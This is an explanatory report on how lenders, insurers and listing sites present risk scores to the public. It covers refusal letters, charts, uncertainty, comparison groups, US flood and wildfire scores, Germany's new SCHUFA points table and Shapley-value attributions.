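A letter that says only that 18 of 100 similar applicants are expected to miss a payment may make the applicant feel that the lender expects them to default. If it says only that 82 are expected to pay on time, the refusal seems absurd. Freeman and colleagues recommend stating the negative outcome, then restating it once as the positive one. The loan letter would then read, "Of 100 applicants with a record like yours, we expect 18 to miss a payment in the next year and 82 to pay on time." They also suggest avoiding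 "your risk" and calling the figure a "risk result", which suits a number that describes a group.

### Points and labels

On the invented scale, the applicant's 18% becomes 531 points. This is the worst score the model can produce, because its four groups all fall between 531 and 638, but it looks close to average on a scale from 100 to 999, where the middle is about 550. The 15% cut-off is also at 550, and an applicant who knows this can at least see that they missed it by 19 points. Anyone who publishes a points score should therefore also give the range of scores people get, the cut-off and the probability behind the score.

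The closest thing to a points score in the health research is "heart age", which expresses the risk of heart disease in years. In one study, people remembered their heart age better than percentages after two weeks. But readers can compare a heart age with their real age, and they have no such natural comparison for 531 points.

Labels are easier to misunderstand because people already have their own idea of what they mean. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten randomised trials of written information about side effects. People who read verbal descriptions thought side effects were more likely than people who read numbers did, and common terms led them to overestimate the risk. For example, the European Commission defines a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, but readers typically imagine something more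 frequent.

The same person may interpret a word differently depending on how the question is asked. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* examined what people in Scotland understood by "likely". When asked for a frequency, 54% of the scale's users and 53% of the forecasters put "likely" at 50% or less. When users were asked for a degree of certainty or a percentage chance, only 16% and 18%, respectively, put it that low. The forecasters were split too, which suggests that an institution's own staff may not agree on what "high risk" means.

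A label such as "high" or "low" also contains a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so the same percentage can get different labels in different settings. A 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke is enough for a doctor in England to offer a statin, while the invented lender accepts applicants with a 10% risk of a missed payment.

Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence that labels help people recognise which category their result falls into, though other research in the project showed that words such as "normal" or "positive" can amplify people's reactions to a number. Most studies of preferences found that people prefer numbers, with or without words, to words alone. A statement such as "18 in 100, which is above our limit of 15 in 100" gives the applicant the category and the rule that produced it, so the label "high risk" is unnecessary.

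### Pictures of the number

An icon array is a grid of small symbols, usually 100, with some of them coloured. For the applicant, 18 figures would be coloured and 82 plain. Its advantage is that readers also see the people who pay on time. Drawing only the 18 coloured figures makes the risk seem larger, and Ancker and colleagues consider the evidence for this strong. The effect is weaker for larger probabilities, so it would matter less at 18% than at 1%.

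Adding a complete array to a written rate, by contrast, does not seem to change how large or worrying a risk feels, so it is safe to add one to the sentence about the 18 and the 82. People remember arrays of human figures better than arrays of blocks. They can also tell more easily which of two risks is larger when the coloured figures are grouped together rather than scattered across the grid.

Bars are better for comparing the applicant's 18% with the 15% cut-off or another group's 6%. Benda and colleagues found that people tend to prefer bar charts to icon arrays for showing differences. The main danger is the choice of axis. If the axis starts at zero, the 18% bar is three times as tall as the 6% bar, but if it starts at 5%, the 18% bar is 13 times as tall. The top of the axis also matters. A bar for 18% fills less than a fifth of a chart that ends at 100%, but nine-tenths of one that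 ends at 20%.

A dial works like a bent bar and has the same problem, but readers are used to speedometers and may also see a needle near the end as danger. In one study, people remembered a risk better from a speedometer or an icon array than from a percentage alone. That is a reason to consider a dial for a single number, but dials are a poor choice for comparing several.

Designers often add green, amber and red bands to dials and bars. The Making Numbers Meaningful team did not compare colour separately, so the best guide is the evidence on verbal labels, which are similar to colours. If red starts at the lender's 15% cut-off, applicants at 14.9% and 15.1% get different colours although their risks are almost the same, while applicants at 15.1% and 60% get the same colour. Designers can properly use colour to mark where the decision changes, provided they also explain this in words on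 the chart. The words also help readers who cannot distinguish red from green.

A risk ladder is a scale, often vertical, that shows a risk among other risks. It suits very small probabilities, for which an icon array would need thousands of symbols. Many ladders use a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the risk by the same amount. On a ladder from 0.1% to 100%, 6% would be 59% of the way up and 18% would be 75% of the way up, so a threefold difference looks small and both risks look high. Five findings showed that logarithmic scales with comparison risks made a risk seem larger than the "1 in X" format did, although researchers could not separate the effect of the scale from that of the comparisons.

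Freeman and colleagues recommend a linear scale that stops at a suitable maximum, with a description of the kind of person whose risk would be that high. For the loan, a scale from 0% to 20% would fit all four groups. The lender would have to mark the 20% clearly, or an applicant near the top of the scale would assume that default was almost certain.

### Readers who find numbers or charts difficult

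Readers differ in numeracy (skill with numbers) and graph literacy (skill in reading charts), so a format that helps one reader can be useless to another. Ancker and colleagues describe a study in which a logarithmic scale with an added population risk helped only highly numerate people tell different levels of risk apart. In another study, a second icon array showing the population average did not help, and it may have made less numerate readers worse at distinguishing risks.

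*Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* cites earlier research in which people better understood displays that showed both the part and the whole, and these displays seemed especially helpful to people with low numeracy. That favours the complete icon array. Simple absolute numbers also help, since highly numerate people have a clear advantage in comparing ratios but not absolute differences. The lender should do the arithmetic so that an applicant doesn't have to subtract 15 from 18 to find out by how much they missed the limit.

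Low graph literacy is a reason to print the value on every bar. Someone who judges a bar by its height without checking the axis will be misled by a distorted chart, but can still read "18 in 100" above the bar. In Ancker and colleagues' review, five of eight findings showed that people calculated more accurately with numbers and graphics together than with either alone.

### Showing uncertainty

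"18 in 100" already implies that the lender doesn't know which 18 of the 100 applicants will miss a payment. If the lender is also unsure whether 18 is the right number, that needs a separate sentence.

Suppose the estimate rests on 400 past borrowers with both risk factors, of whom 72 missed a payment. A sample of that size could differ from the true rate by chance, and a standard 95% confidence interval shows roughly by how much:

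18% ± 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 400) ≈ 18% ± 4 percentage points

The range is about 14% to 22%, which includes the 15% cut-off. The lender therefore cannot rule out that the group's true rate is below the cut-off, and the applicant has good reason to want to know that. With 4,000 past borrowers, the range would shrink to between 17% and 19%, all of it above the cut-off, so the uncertainty would not affect the decision.

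Readers can mistake such a range for the best and worst cases for them personally. The lender could avoid this by writing, "Our best estimate is that 18 in 100 borrowers like you miss a payment. We have records for only 400 such borrowers, so the true number could be from about 14 to 22." The lender can add that nobody knows whether this applicant will miss a payment. The range covers only chance variation in the sample, not a wrong entry in the applicant's file or a recession since the lender collected the data.

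Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence that people answer questions more accurately from a single figure than from a range. In the most credible of the three findings, readers did better with one percentage than when they had to pick out the top of a range. Ranges may also make a risk seem larger. They did so in five of 12 findings, and the other seven showed no difference. A general disclaimer such as "we cannot predict the future of any one person" did not change how people perceived the risk.

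There is little evidence that giving a range reduces trust, though institutions sometimes leave ranges out for fear that it will. Ancker and colleagues identified only five relevant findings, too few to settle the question. In one of them, readers considered an estimate less credible when it came with a wide confidence interval, but not when the interval was narrow. This is reasonable, because an estimate of 14% to 22% deserves less confidence than one of 17% to 19%.

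## Comparing the score with similar people and places

A refused applicant who reads that they have an 18 in 100 chance of missing a payment may not know whether that is high, because few people know how often borrowers miss payments. The lender can add one of several figures for comparison, and each gives a different impression of the same 18%.

### One applicant and three comparisons

The invented lender could put any of these sentences in its letter, and all of them would be true:

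- "Among all our applicants, the figure is 7 in 100, and your estimate is higher than that of 96 in 100 applicants."
- "Among applicants who have also missed a payment but have a low card balance, the figure is 10 in 100."
- "We accept applicants up to 15 in 100."

The comparison with all applicants makes this applicant look like an extreme case. The 96 is correct, since only 4% of applicants have both risk factors and everyone else scores lower. But a rank does not show how much higher the applicant's risk is. If everyone without both risk factors had a 17% risk, the applicant would still rank above 96 in 100. The rank also depends on who else applies. If an advertising campaign attracted enough people with both risk factors to make them a fifth of applicants, the same person would still have an 18% risk but would rank above only 80 in 100. A reader who sees "96 in 100" near "18 in 100"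 may also mistake the 96 for the chance of missing a payment.

Comparing the applicant with people who differ only in having a low card balance shrinks the gap from 11 points to 8 and makes the balance look like the problem. If the lender instead chose applicants with a high balance and no missed payment, whose risk is 8%, the gap would be 10 points and the missed payment would look like the problem. Both gaps are real, but they overlap because each includes the extra 6 points from having both a high balance and a missed payment.

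The applicant missed the cut-off by 3 points, so the refusal looks like a near miss. The cut-off is the only one of these figures that explains the decision. But it is a rule, so comparing the score with it doesn't show whether most applicants pass easily or narrowly.

Whoever picks the comparison therefore influences how the reader sees the risk. A lender that wants the refusal to seem obvious will choose the average for all applicants. An adviser helping the applicant to complain might choose the cut-off, or the 12.7% average for everyone with an earlier missed payment. No choice is neutral, but a writer can match the comparison to the question. A refusal letter should give the cut-off first, because it settled the decision. The average for all applicants should come next, to show how large the risk is. The 10% figure should come later, with the advice on what the applicant could change.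 The earlier study with a second icon array suggests that giving every comparison at once could backfire.

Readers may find a comparison more useful when the group is close to their own situation. Girmay and Möhrle (2025), in *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, report how 14 dairy farmers rated four ways to explain a cow's risk of mastitis, an udder infection. Many liked a comparison with the rest of the herd, partly because herds differ so much. The comparison's median ratings were 4 out of 5 for comprehensibility and 3.5 for trust, lower than the 5 and 4 for a set of simple rules about healthy ranges. These are the opinions of a very small group, and nobody tested what the farmers had understood.

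### Background information for non-experts

A lender can also add context by explaining how the model works and why it uses certain data. *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a model that sets car insurance prices. The 80 participants were aged 18 to 35 and knew little about AI or insurance. They advised a fictional customer, Marianne, who wanted to insure the car she shared with her daughter. Every participant saw a card for each feature, showing how much that feature had raised or lowered Marianne's price.

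The researchers then divided participants into four groups of 20. One group got contextual information: an introduction to the model and the cards, a note from an insurance specialist on why each feature matters, and a card stating that gender did not affect the price. A second got tools for exploration that let them, for example, re-sort the cards and see the price for a different car. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

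The researchers measured understanding by asking participants to mark 22 statements as "true", "false" or "I don't know". One type of statement was that a feature would probably affect another person's price differently. Participants then rated their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Average result | With context | Without context | With exploration | Without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
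| Correct answers out of 22 | 15.49 | 14.34 | 14.68 | 15.13 |
| Satisfaction out of 6 | 4.68 | 3.96 | 4.53 | 4.11 |

With context, people answered about one more question correctly on average. If context made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 6 of 100 such experiments (p = 0.06), just missing the usual standard of 5 in 100. The evidence that context made people more satisfied was much stronger (p = 0.0003). Exploration also made people more satisfied (p = 0.03), but it did not improve their understanding, and they averaged slightly fewer correct answers. A company that asked customers only whether they liked the explanation would keep both additions, even though the evidence that context helps people understand is weak and there is none that exploration does.

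Bove and colleagues suspect that people expect so little openness from insurers that almost any explanation pleases them. They also point out that interactive tools had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, improving understanding but not satisfaction. Bove's study can't show which of the three pieces of context helped, and none of the three compared Marianne with other drivers. It therefore supports adding a sentence on why a lender looks at card balances, but it doesn't help the lender choose between the 7% and the 10%.

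Companies could also generate such background text automatically. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, present a program that sends ChatGPT a chart of how much each feature raised or lowered a score, along with plain names and descriptions of the features and the purpose of the model. ChatGPT then writes an explanation. Five lay readers and two doctors rated explanations of a model that predicts liver disease on a scale from 1 to 5. The lay readers gave the chart alone an average of 1.55, the chart with a generic ChatGPT text 2.64, and the chart with a text that used the added context 3.28. The doctors' average ratings rose less, from 3.25 to 3.9 and 4.2.

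These figures measure only perceived understandability, so the readers may have understood the model no better than before. For a patient with a high level of one liver enzyme, ChatGPT's contextual text also mentioned alcohol as a possible cause, although the data contained only laboratory results and basic personal details. During development, ChatGPT had sometimes confused the average prediction for everyone in the data with the patient's own prediction. The developers added definitions to its instructions to prevent this, but an institution that generates explanations this way would still need to check them for both kinds of error.

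### An area's average and a single house

When a score describes a building, the comparison group is often the land around it. Suppose a flood map treats a neighbourhood of 100 houses as one unit. Twenty stand beside a stream and have a 4% chance of flooding each year, while the other 80 stand on higher ground and have a 0.25% chance. The average is:

(20 × 4% + 80 × 0.25%) ÷ 100 = 1%

The map shows a 1% yearly flood risk for every address. This is right on average, since about one house a year would flood, so an analyst who checked the map's calibration across the neighbourhood would find nothing wrong. But the risk is actually 4% for the houses by the stream and 0.25% for those on the hill, so every owner who takes 1% as the risk to their own house will be misled.

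If a map gives a house by a stream and a house on a hill the same colour, anyone who knows the street can see that the map is too coarse to tell them apart. A reader who sees only a single score on a property page cannot make that comparison. The text beside the score should therefore explain which data describe the house and which describe the area, for example: "We calculated this score from the slope and vegetation around your street. We did not take your roof into account."

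That example is close to a real case. When California proposed new rules on wildfire scores, the California Department of Insurance's *Mitigation in Rating Plans and Wildfire Risk Models* (2022) noted that one common score used only vegetation, slope and access for firefighters. Replacing a flammable roof would not have changed that score.

A more detailed map solves this only if the data are equally detailed. A modeller can calculate a separate flood risk for every address, but if the model predicts 20 cm of water and the doorstep is 30 cm above the ground, whether it correctly shows the house staying dry depends on whether anyone recorded the doorstep's height. A figure for one address looks more exact than a figure for a neighbourhood, even when the modeller has guessed the details. Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Removes "Suspicious" Climate Data From Listings* (2025) quotes a commentator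 who says that a model may be good enough for some questions, but that people need much more accuracy when they are about to spend their life savings on one house.

Readers can check a score against past events, but it is easy to infer too much from those events. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 67% chance of staying dry for 40 years, if each year is independent. Most owners of such houses will therefore never have seen a flood there, and their experience does not show that the 1% is wrong. With a 10% chance each year, only about 1.5% of houses would stay dry that long, so 40 dry years would be a good reason to doubt the figure, unless the climate or the drainage had changed. A hundred dry houses on the same street would add little evidence, because one storm would probably flood many of them together.

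Official maps can also falsely reassure people. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) draws the American flood maps, whose high-risk zones cover places with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. Over a 30-year mortgage, 1% a year amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood. The zones leave out heavy rainfall and future changes in climate, so buyers may be wrong to assume that a house outside them is safe. Fortune (2025) reports an estimate by the listing site Realtor.com that roughly 2 million homes could face a flood risk that their owners don't know about and may not be insured against. The estimate relies on a model from First Street, which calculates climate risks for individual properties, and the model's accuracy is disputed.

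### The dispute over scores on property listings

In autumn 2024, Zillow, the largest American listing site, announced that it would show First Street's risk scores for flood, wildfire, wind, heat and air quality. In November 2025 it removed them from more than a million listings. According to The Real Deal's *Zillow drops climate risk scores after industry pushback* (2025), the removal followed complaints from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which runs a large database of homes for sale. One buyer had cancelled a viewing after seeing a house's flood rating, and sellers had no way to challenge their scores.

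CRMLS accepted flood scores but objected to the stated probabilities and the flood map layers, pointing to homes that had not flooded for decades, according to *Zillow Quietly Removes Climate Risk Scores From Listings* (Garza, 2025). Its chief executive, Art Carter, told Inman (2025) that most of the predictions had stood for almost five years and had turned out "very wrong". Whether he is right depends on the size of the probabilities and how many independent areas they cover. The proper test is the calibration check described earlier, using floods instead of missed payments. A bare score gives no expected number of floods to compare with the actual number, so removing the probabilities makes a listing harder to test and challenge without making it more accurate.

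USC Dornsife reports that First Street's chief executive, Matthew Eby, has defended the company's data as highly accurate in the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. Accuracy on fires would not show that the company's flood scores are accurate. Critics also note that First Street's results differ sharply from those of other companies, according to Business Report's *How climate risk scores are causing friction in the US housing market*. A buyer who sees only one company's score cannot know this. Still, the alternative to these scores is often an old government map, and Bloomberg Government's *Zillow Deleting Home Climate Risk Scores Reveals Limits of Data* (2025) describes the ratings as a big improvement on those maps.

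Zillow now links to First Street's website instead of showing the scores, but its rival Redfin kept them. In Online Marketplaces' *Redfin To Continue Showing Climate Data on Listings Despite Zillow Rollback*, Redfin admits that the data are imperfect but argues that buyers find them valuable. Business Report says Redfin and Realtor.com now let sellers opt out or limit how the data appear. In April 2026, a group of US lawmakers wrote to the listing sites and CRMLS urging them to keep climate risk information available, according to the Office of Rep. Casten (2026).

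Nebraska took the opposite side in 2026, when its attorney general sued First Street. In *State of Nebraska v. First Street Technology, Inc*, the state alleges that the company presents speculative predictions as facts, ignores some of the measures owners take to protect their homes, and refuses to consider complaints about wrong property data. It also alleges that owners have been unable to sell or have had to accept much lower offers.

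A bad score can put buyers off a whole area, including houses that are safer than the score suggests. But a lower price is not always unfair. If the score is right, hiding it only moves the loss from the seller to the buyer. If the score is wrong for the house, the owner has a real grievance and needs a way to correct the score. Some buyers are also not put off by risk. Realtor.com found in *Climate Risk Isn't Stopping Home Buyers* (2026) that shoppers in some of the most expensive markets still considered high-risk homes over lower-risk ones nearby, although interest in a listing does not show what people will pay.

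Letting sellers opt out of showing a score can mislead buyers. Sellers whose homes have bad scores have the most to gain from opting out. If many of them do, the homes that still show a score will be safer than average, and a moderate score will look worse beside them than it should. Buyers may also assume that a home without a score is low-risk. A listing site could reduce this risk by saying "the seller has chosen not to show this score" in place of the number.

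### Wildfire scores from insurers

California gives homeowners the route to a correction that sellers on Zillow lacked, but only for the scores insurers use to set prices. Before the rule, many customers did not know that these scores existed and had no right to appeal, according to United Policyholders, a consumer group. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2022) contains the full text, which took effect on 14 October 2022. An insurer that charges more or less because of wildfire risk must send the customer the score in writing, together with:

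- the range of possible scores and where this one falls within it
- the effect of the score on the premium
- a detailed explanation that refers to the features of the property that influenced the score
- the measures that would lower the score and how much each would save

The insurer must send all this within 15 days of a completed application, at least 45 days before a renewal and at least 75 days before it drops a customer. Customers can appeal orally or in writing, and the insurer has 30 days to reply with a decision. The California Department of Insurance says the insurer may have to change the score after an appeal.

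The rule also limits how far an insurer can assume that a house is typical of its surroundings. Insurers must take account of ten protective measures on the property, such as a fire-resistant roof or a five-foot strip around the building that contains nothing flammable. They must also give credit for certain community fire safety programmes, so what the neighbours do can still affect the price. The public may inspect the models that insurers file with the state, even if a developer claims that they are trade secrets, while German borrowers have no comparable right.

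The state has since added to the rule with two new laws. Assembly Bill 1 requires the California Department of Insurance to review the list of protective measures regularly, and Senate Bill 429 lets the department fund a public wildfire model. In Insurify's *California Set to Launch First Public Wildfire Model for Home Insurance*, the head of Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, still complains that insurers refuse to explain how they calculate wildfire risk. One possible reason is that the rule covers models that classify individual buildings but not those that project an insurer's total losses. Customers can therefore get an explanation of their own score without learning why premiums rose for everyone.

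Colorado has similar requirements. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2026), a state bulletin from April 2026 requires property insurers to disclose the wildfire score, the range of their scores, any available discounts and any appeal rights. Insurers must give customers this information when they apply and then once a year.

Both states require disclosure of the range of scores, but the range does not show how others score, as with the loan applicant's 531 points. If nine in ten insured homes in the state score below 20 out of 100, a house that scores 60 is in the riskiest tenth. If most homes nearby score 80, the same house is still safer than most of its neighbours. An insurer could print both the statewide and local comparisons so that the owner does not assume the house is safe because nearby homes are at greater risk.

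## Publishing the whole scoring rule, as Germany's main credit bureau does

Once a lender has told the applicant about the 18% and the cut-off, it has to explain where the 18% came from. How hard that is depends on whether the lender built a rule simple enough to publish in full or a more complex model, for which it has to work out the reasons for each result afterwards. A common simple rule is an additive points system, in which each criterion earns points and the total is the score.

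### How a points system works

Analysts first divide each criterion into ranges, such as "no missed payments" and "at least one". They then use past cases to estimate how much each range changes the odds of repayment if the other criteria stay the same. These effects multiply the odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On the invented lender's scale, the formula is:

Score = 400 + 60 × log₂(odds of paying on time)

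Logistic regression, the standard method for this, finds the additive rule that best fits the lender's 1,000 applicants:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Every applicant | 543 |
| No earlier missed payment | +58 |
| No high card balance | +39 |

The refused applicant earns neither bonus and scores 543 points, 7 short of the 550 cut-off. A lower card balance would raise the total to 582, enough for the loan. The applicant can work this out without the lender's help.

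The original model gave this applicant 531 points because it allowed for the extra risk of having both problems. An additive rule can't represent that extra risk, so fitting one spreads the error over several groups. It estimates the risk at 16% instead of 18% for people with both problems, and at about 11% or 9% instead of 10% or 8% for people with only one. With a 15% cut-off, every decision stays the same, but with a 17% cut-off, the simple rule would accept people with both problems, whom the original model refuses.

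The lender could fix this by adding a line for the combination to the table. But twelve criteria form 66 possible pairs, and a table with a line for each would be too long for most readers.

### The case for a simple rule

The best argument for publishing the rule is faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the model did. A complete points table is the model, so it matches exactly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, since a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself, and concluded that institutions should use interpretable models for important decisions. An additive rule also avoids the problem of how to divide a joint effect among several factors, which Shapley values try to solve.

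Publication also lets outsiders examine the rule. In 2018, Germany's expert council on consumer affairs, the SVRV, recommended that scoring be understandable to an average consumer. If a score was too complex for that, the council wanted consumer organisations and other non-governmental groups, as well as regulators, to be able to understand it.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA introduced a score of this kind on 17 March 2026. Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* reports that SCHUFA cut the number of inputs from about 250 data points to twelve criteria. The new score replaces six industry-specific scores and the base score for consumers. SCHUFA says consumers and companies now see the same score for the first time.

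Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, lists the points for each criterion:

| Criterion | Points | What earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| Payment disruptions | 100–264 | None on file |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years or more |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | No credit line, or one over two years old |
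| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | None |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | None or one |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 0–66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan, or at most three years left |
| Record on instalment loans | 0–19 | A loan repaid as agreed |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | A current mortgage or a guarantee |
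| Identity check | 0–38 | A completed check |

The maximums add up to 999 and the minimums to 100. A payment disruption is, roughly, an undisputed bill left unpaid after at least two written reminders. While one is open, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells companies that the disruption exists. Everyone who gets a score therefore has at least 100 points from the first criterion. A clean record earns 264 points, the number that stands out in the table, but that is only 164 more than a newly settled disruption earns.

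SCHUFA gives a person 135 points one year after the debt is settled and 152 points after two years. After three years it deletes the entry, which adds 112 points even though the person's finances may be the same as the day before.

### What a first credit card does to the score

Suppose someone with a current account has no credit card and no bank inquiries in the past year. SCHUFA awards 24 points for having no card, none for a card less than six months old, and more as the card ages. The bank's inquiry and the new contract count as one event if they fall within 28 days. SCHUFA awards 117 points for no such events in the past 12 months, 82 for one, 44 for two and none for three or more. If nothing else changes, the effect is as follows:

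| Time | Card | Inquiries and contracts | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the application | 24 | 117 | 141 | – |
| New card | 0 | 82 | 82 | −59 |
| Just over six months | 14 | 82 | 96 | −45 |
| Just over a year | 23 | 117 | 140 | −1 |
| Five years | 59 | 117 | 176 | +35 |
| Fifteen years | 81 | 117 | 198 | +57 |

Someone planning to apply for a loan next month would be better off waiting to get the card. The card can also change a person's score class. According to Expatica, the top class runs from 776 to 999 points, so someone whose score fell from 800 to 741 would drop out of it. Most debit cards would have no effect, because SCHUFA counts only cards with a credit limit.

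How SCHUFA words a reason still matters. A person who wants to know why their score fell will learn more from "one inquiry lowered your score by 35 points" than from "you received 82 points for inquiries".

### Accuracy, gaming and secrecy

Using fewer criteria may make the score less accurate. Huertas warns that lenders may need extra data or models of their own to distinguish between borrowers as well as before. SCHUFA replies that its corporate customers' tests confirmed a high level of predictive accuracy, but that doesn't show that the new score is as accurate as the old one. Comparing the two scores' Gini coefficients on the same borrowers would show whether accuracy fell.

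Some lenders evidently want more than twelve criteria. Banks can also buy a separate mortgage score with different criteria and weights, according to research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung discussed in IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026). Business customers can get further information from a pool of up to 40 items, such as the number of existing loans. The commentary accepts that a bank should not assess a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 consumer loan, but objects that these products fall outside the transparency SCHUFA advertises. SCHUFA denied that it is less transparent than it claims, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

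Many companies also still use the old scores. By March 2026, about a quarter of the companies that had bought industry scores had switched to the new score, and both systems will run until the end of 2028. A refused applicant may therefore recalculate the new score correctly and learn nothing about the decision, because the bank used an old one. In its letter, the bank needs to name the score it used and any other checks, such as income, that affected the result.

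A public rule also lets people game their score by raising it without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by keeping an old credit card they never use. If enough people do this, card age will predict repayment less well. However, SCHUFA lists the ability to influence one's score among its design principles, and paying bills on time raises the score because people who do so are more likely to repay. A scorer can limit the harm from gaming by giving most weight to behaviour that is hard to fake and by checking regularly that each criterion still predicts repayment.

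SCHUFA gives up less by revealing its method than a lender might, because a rival that copied the table would still need files on about 68 million people. A lender whose main advantage is a better formula has a stronger reason to keep it secret.

### Complaints after the change

The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) examined cases that people brought to its member advice centres from March to May 2026. In its report, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), several consumers say their rating fell although neither their finances nor their payment behaviour had changed. One had more than €300,000 in available cash and no debts, but a score of 695. The points table shows that the money didn't help because none of the twelve criteria covers savings or income.

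People can use the table to understand their current score, but not why it fell from the old one. For that they would also need the old rule, which SCHUFA kept secret. SCHUFA warns consumers that the two scales are not comparable, so an old score of 98.5% does not become 985 points. It says 83% of people stayed in the same class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, mostly from the top class to the second. If those shares apply to all 68 million people on file, more than 5 million moved down. An honest explanation to them would begin by saying that SCHUFA had changed the rule.

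Another consumer asked specific questions and received only a general account of the method. SCHUFA told one who disputed the score that it was correct and could not be changed. A public formula is also little help to someone who can't get the data in it corrected. When a third consumer wanted to correct the length of time at an address, SCHUFA asked for an official certificate of residence, which the consumer would have had to pay for.

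Consumers also found some criteria illogical, particularly those that penalise people for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. If someone's only bank contract is a ten-year-old current account with an overdraft, switching banks could lower their score by 84 points: 35 for the new inquiry and contract, and 49 if SCHUFA stops counting the old account. Some consumers felt they had to stay with a provider to protect their score. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on a solution for changes of contract.

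SCHUFA has also defended its treatment of inquiries, replying that they now make up around 20% of the score, down from 40% in the old score for banks. This fits the table, where the two inquiry criteria account for 216 of the 999 points.

The consumer federation chose particularly striking cases and says these cases do not show how common such problems are, either among people seeking advice or in the population. The cases can show that an explanation failed a particular person, but they only weakly support the federation's broader conclusion that they reveal "structural deficits" in scoring.

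### Recalculating a score and understanding it

One consumer asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" The points table gives the size of the effect, from 0 to 94 points, but not the reason for it. SCHUFA says that people who have lived at an address for only a short time have a higher risk of payment difficulties. This statistical association does not explain why the two go together, nor does it mean that moving makes anyone less reliable.

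SCHUFA explains its credit card criterion more fully, saying that someone who has had a card for years has had time to show that they can handle the obligation. Another consumer took this criterion to mean that living on credit for longer is better, but a person can hold a card for 15 years and pay the bill in full every month. The consumer misunderstood the criterion despite knowing the points, and a sentence about what it measures might have prevented this.

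A useful explanation of the address criterion would separate the evidence from guesses about causes. SCHUFA could state how many of 100 recent movers later failed to pay, compared with 100 people who had similar records but had not moved for 20 years. It could add that it does not know whether moving itself affects whether people pay. The records have to be similar because recent movers may also have newer bank contracts, for which the rule already deducts points.

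The same evidence would help settle a complaint from a 22-year-old who felt penalised for being young. A 22-year-old with no payment problems, a four-year-old bank contract, no credit card or loans, no recent inquiries and a completed identity check would get 737 points after a recent move, which is below the top class. Of the 262 missing points, 197 depend on the age of the bank contract, the credit card and the address, and nobody aged 22 could have earned all 197.

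Jäger reports SCHUFA's response that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are in the top two classes and that the new score can improve quickly. Young people can therefore score well, but SCHUFA would have to check the score's calibration separately for younger and older people to find out whether it is accurate for the young.

Publishing the rule also doesn't guarantee that people will look at it. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a survey from around the time of the launch in which most Germans had never looked up their score and few understood how scoring worked.

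### The ban on address data

Section 37a's ban on address data has also posed a legal problem for the address criterion since November 2026. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's trade association, had objected to the draft law's lack of exceptions. A month before the ban took effect, Hartmann (2026), in *Schufa*, still described a score with twelve criteria.

It is unclear whether SCHUFA has since dropped the criterion. The ban seems more naturally read as covering it, because SCHUFA has to use address records to calculate how long someone has lived at an address, and the ban has no exception for figures derived from those records. SCHUFA could argue that the ban concerns where people live and that the length of a stay reveals nothing about the neighbourhood, so a court may have to decide.

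If SCHUFA deleted the address criterion, the maximum score would fall from 999 to 905. Someone who had lived at the same address for 20 years would lose 94 points, while someone who had just moved would lose none. SCHUFA would probably need to recalculate the other weights, since people who stay at one address longer may also keep their bank accounts longer. It would then have to publish a new table and mark the old one as out of date, so that consumers don't mistake a change in the rule for a change in their own record.

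## Deriving reasons from a complex model

A person with a SCHUFA score can look up every criterion in the points table. A lender whose model combines hundreds of features has no table short enough to publish, and its staff can't find the reasons for a refusal by inspecting the model. But they can run the model on altered versions of the applicant's record and see how the prediction changes. From those changes they calculate a feature attribution, which divides the score among the features and shows how much each one raised or lowered it.

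The invented lender's original model has only four possible results, from 6% to 18%, so anyone can check by hand how an attribution method works on it.

### Shapley values

Every attribution needs a baseline, a record or set of records to compare the applicant with. If the lender chooses an applicant with neither risk factor, it has to explain the 12 percentage points between 6% and 18%. Its analysts start from the baseline record and switch one feature at a time to the applicant's value. The size of each step depends on the order:

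| Order | Missed payment adds | High card balance adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 4 (6% to 10%) | 8 (10% to 18%) | 12 |
| Card balance first | 10 (8% to 18%) | 2 (6% to 8%) | 12 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 12 |

A feature's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds over all the orders. That is (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 points for the missed payment and (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 for the balance, which together make up the 12-point gap. Shapley values split the 6 points that arise only when both problems are present equally, so each feature gets 3 of them in addition to the points it adds alone (4 for the missed payment and 2 for the balance).

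The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to share the gains from a cooperative game among its players. For feature j in a model with n features, it is:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

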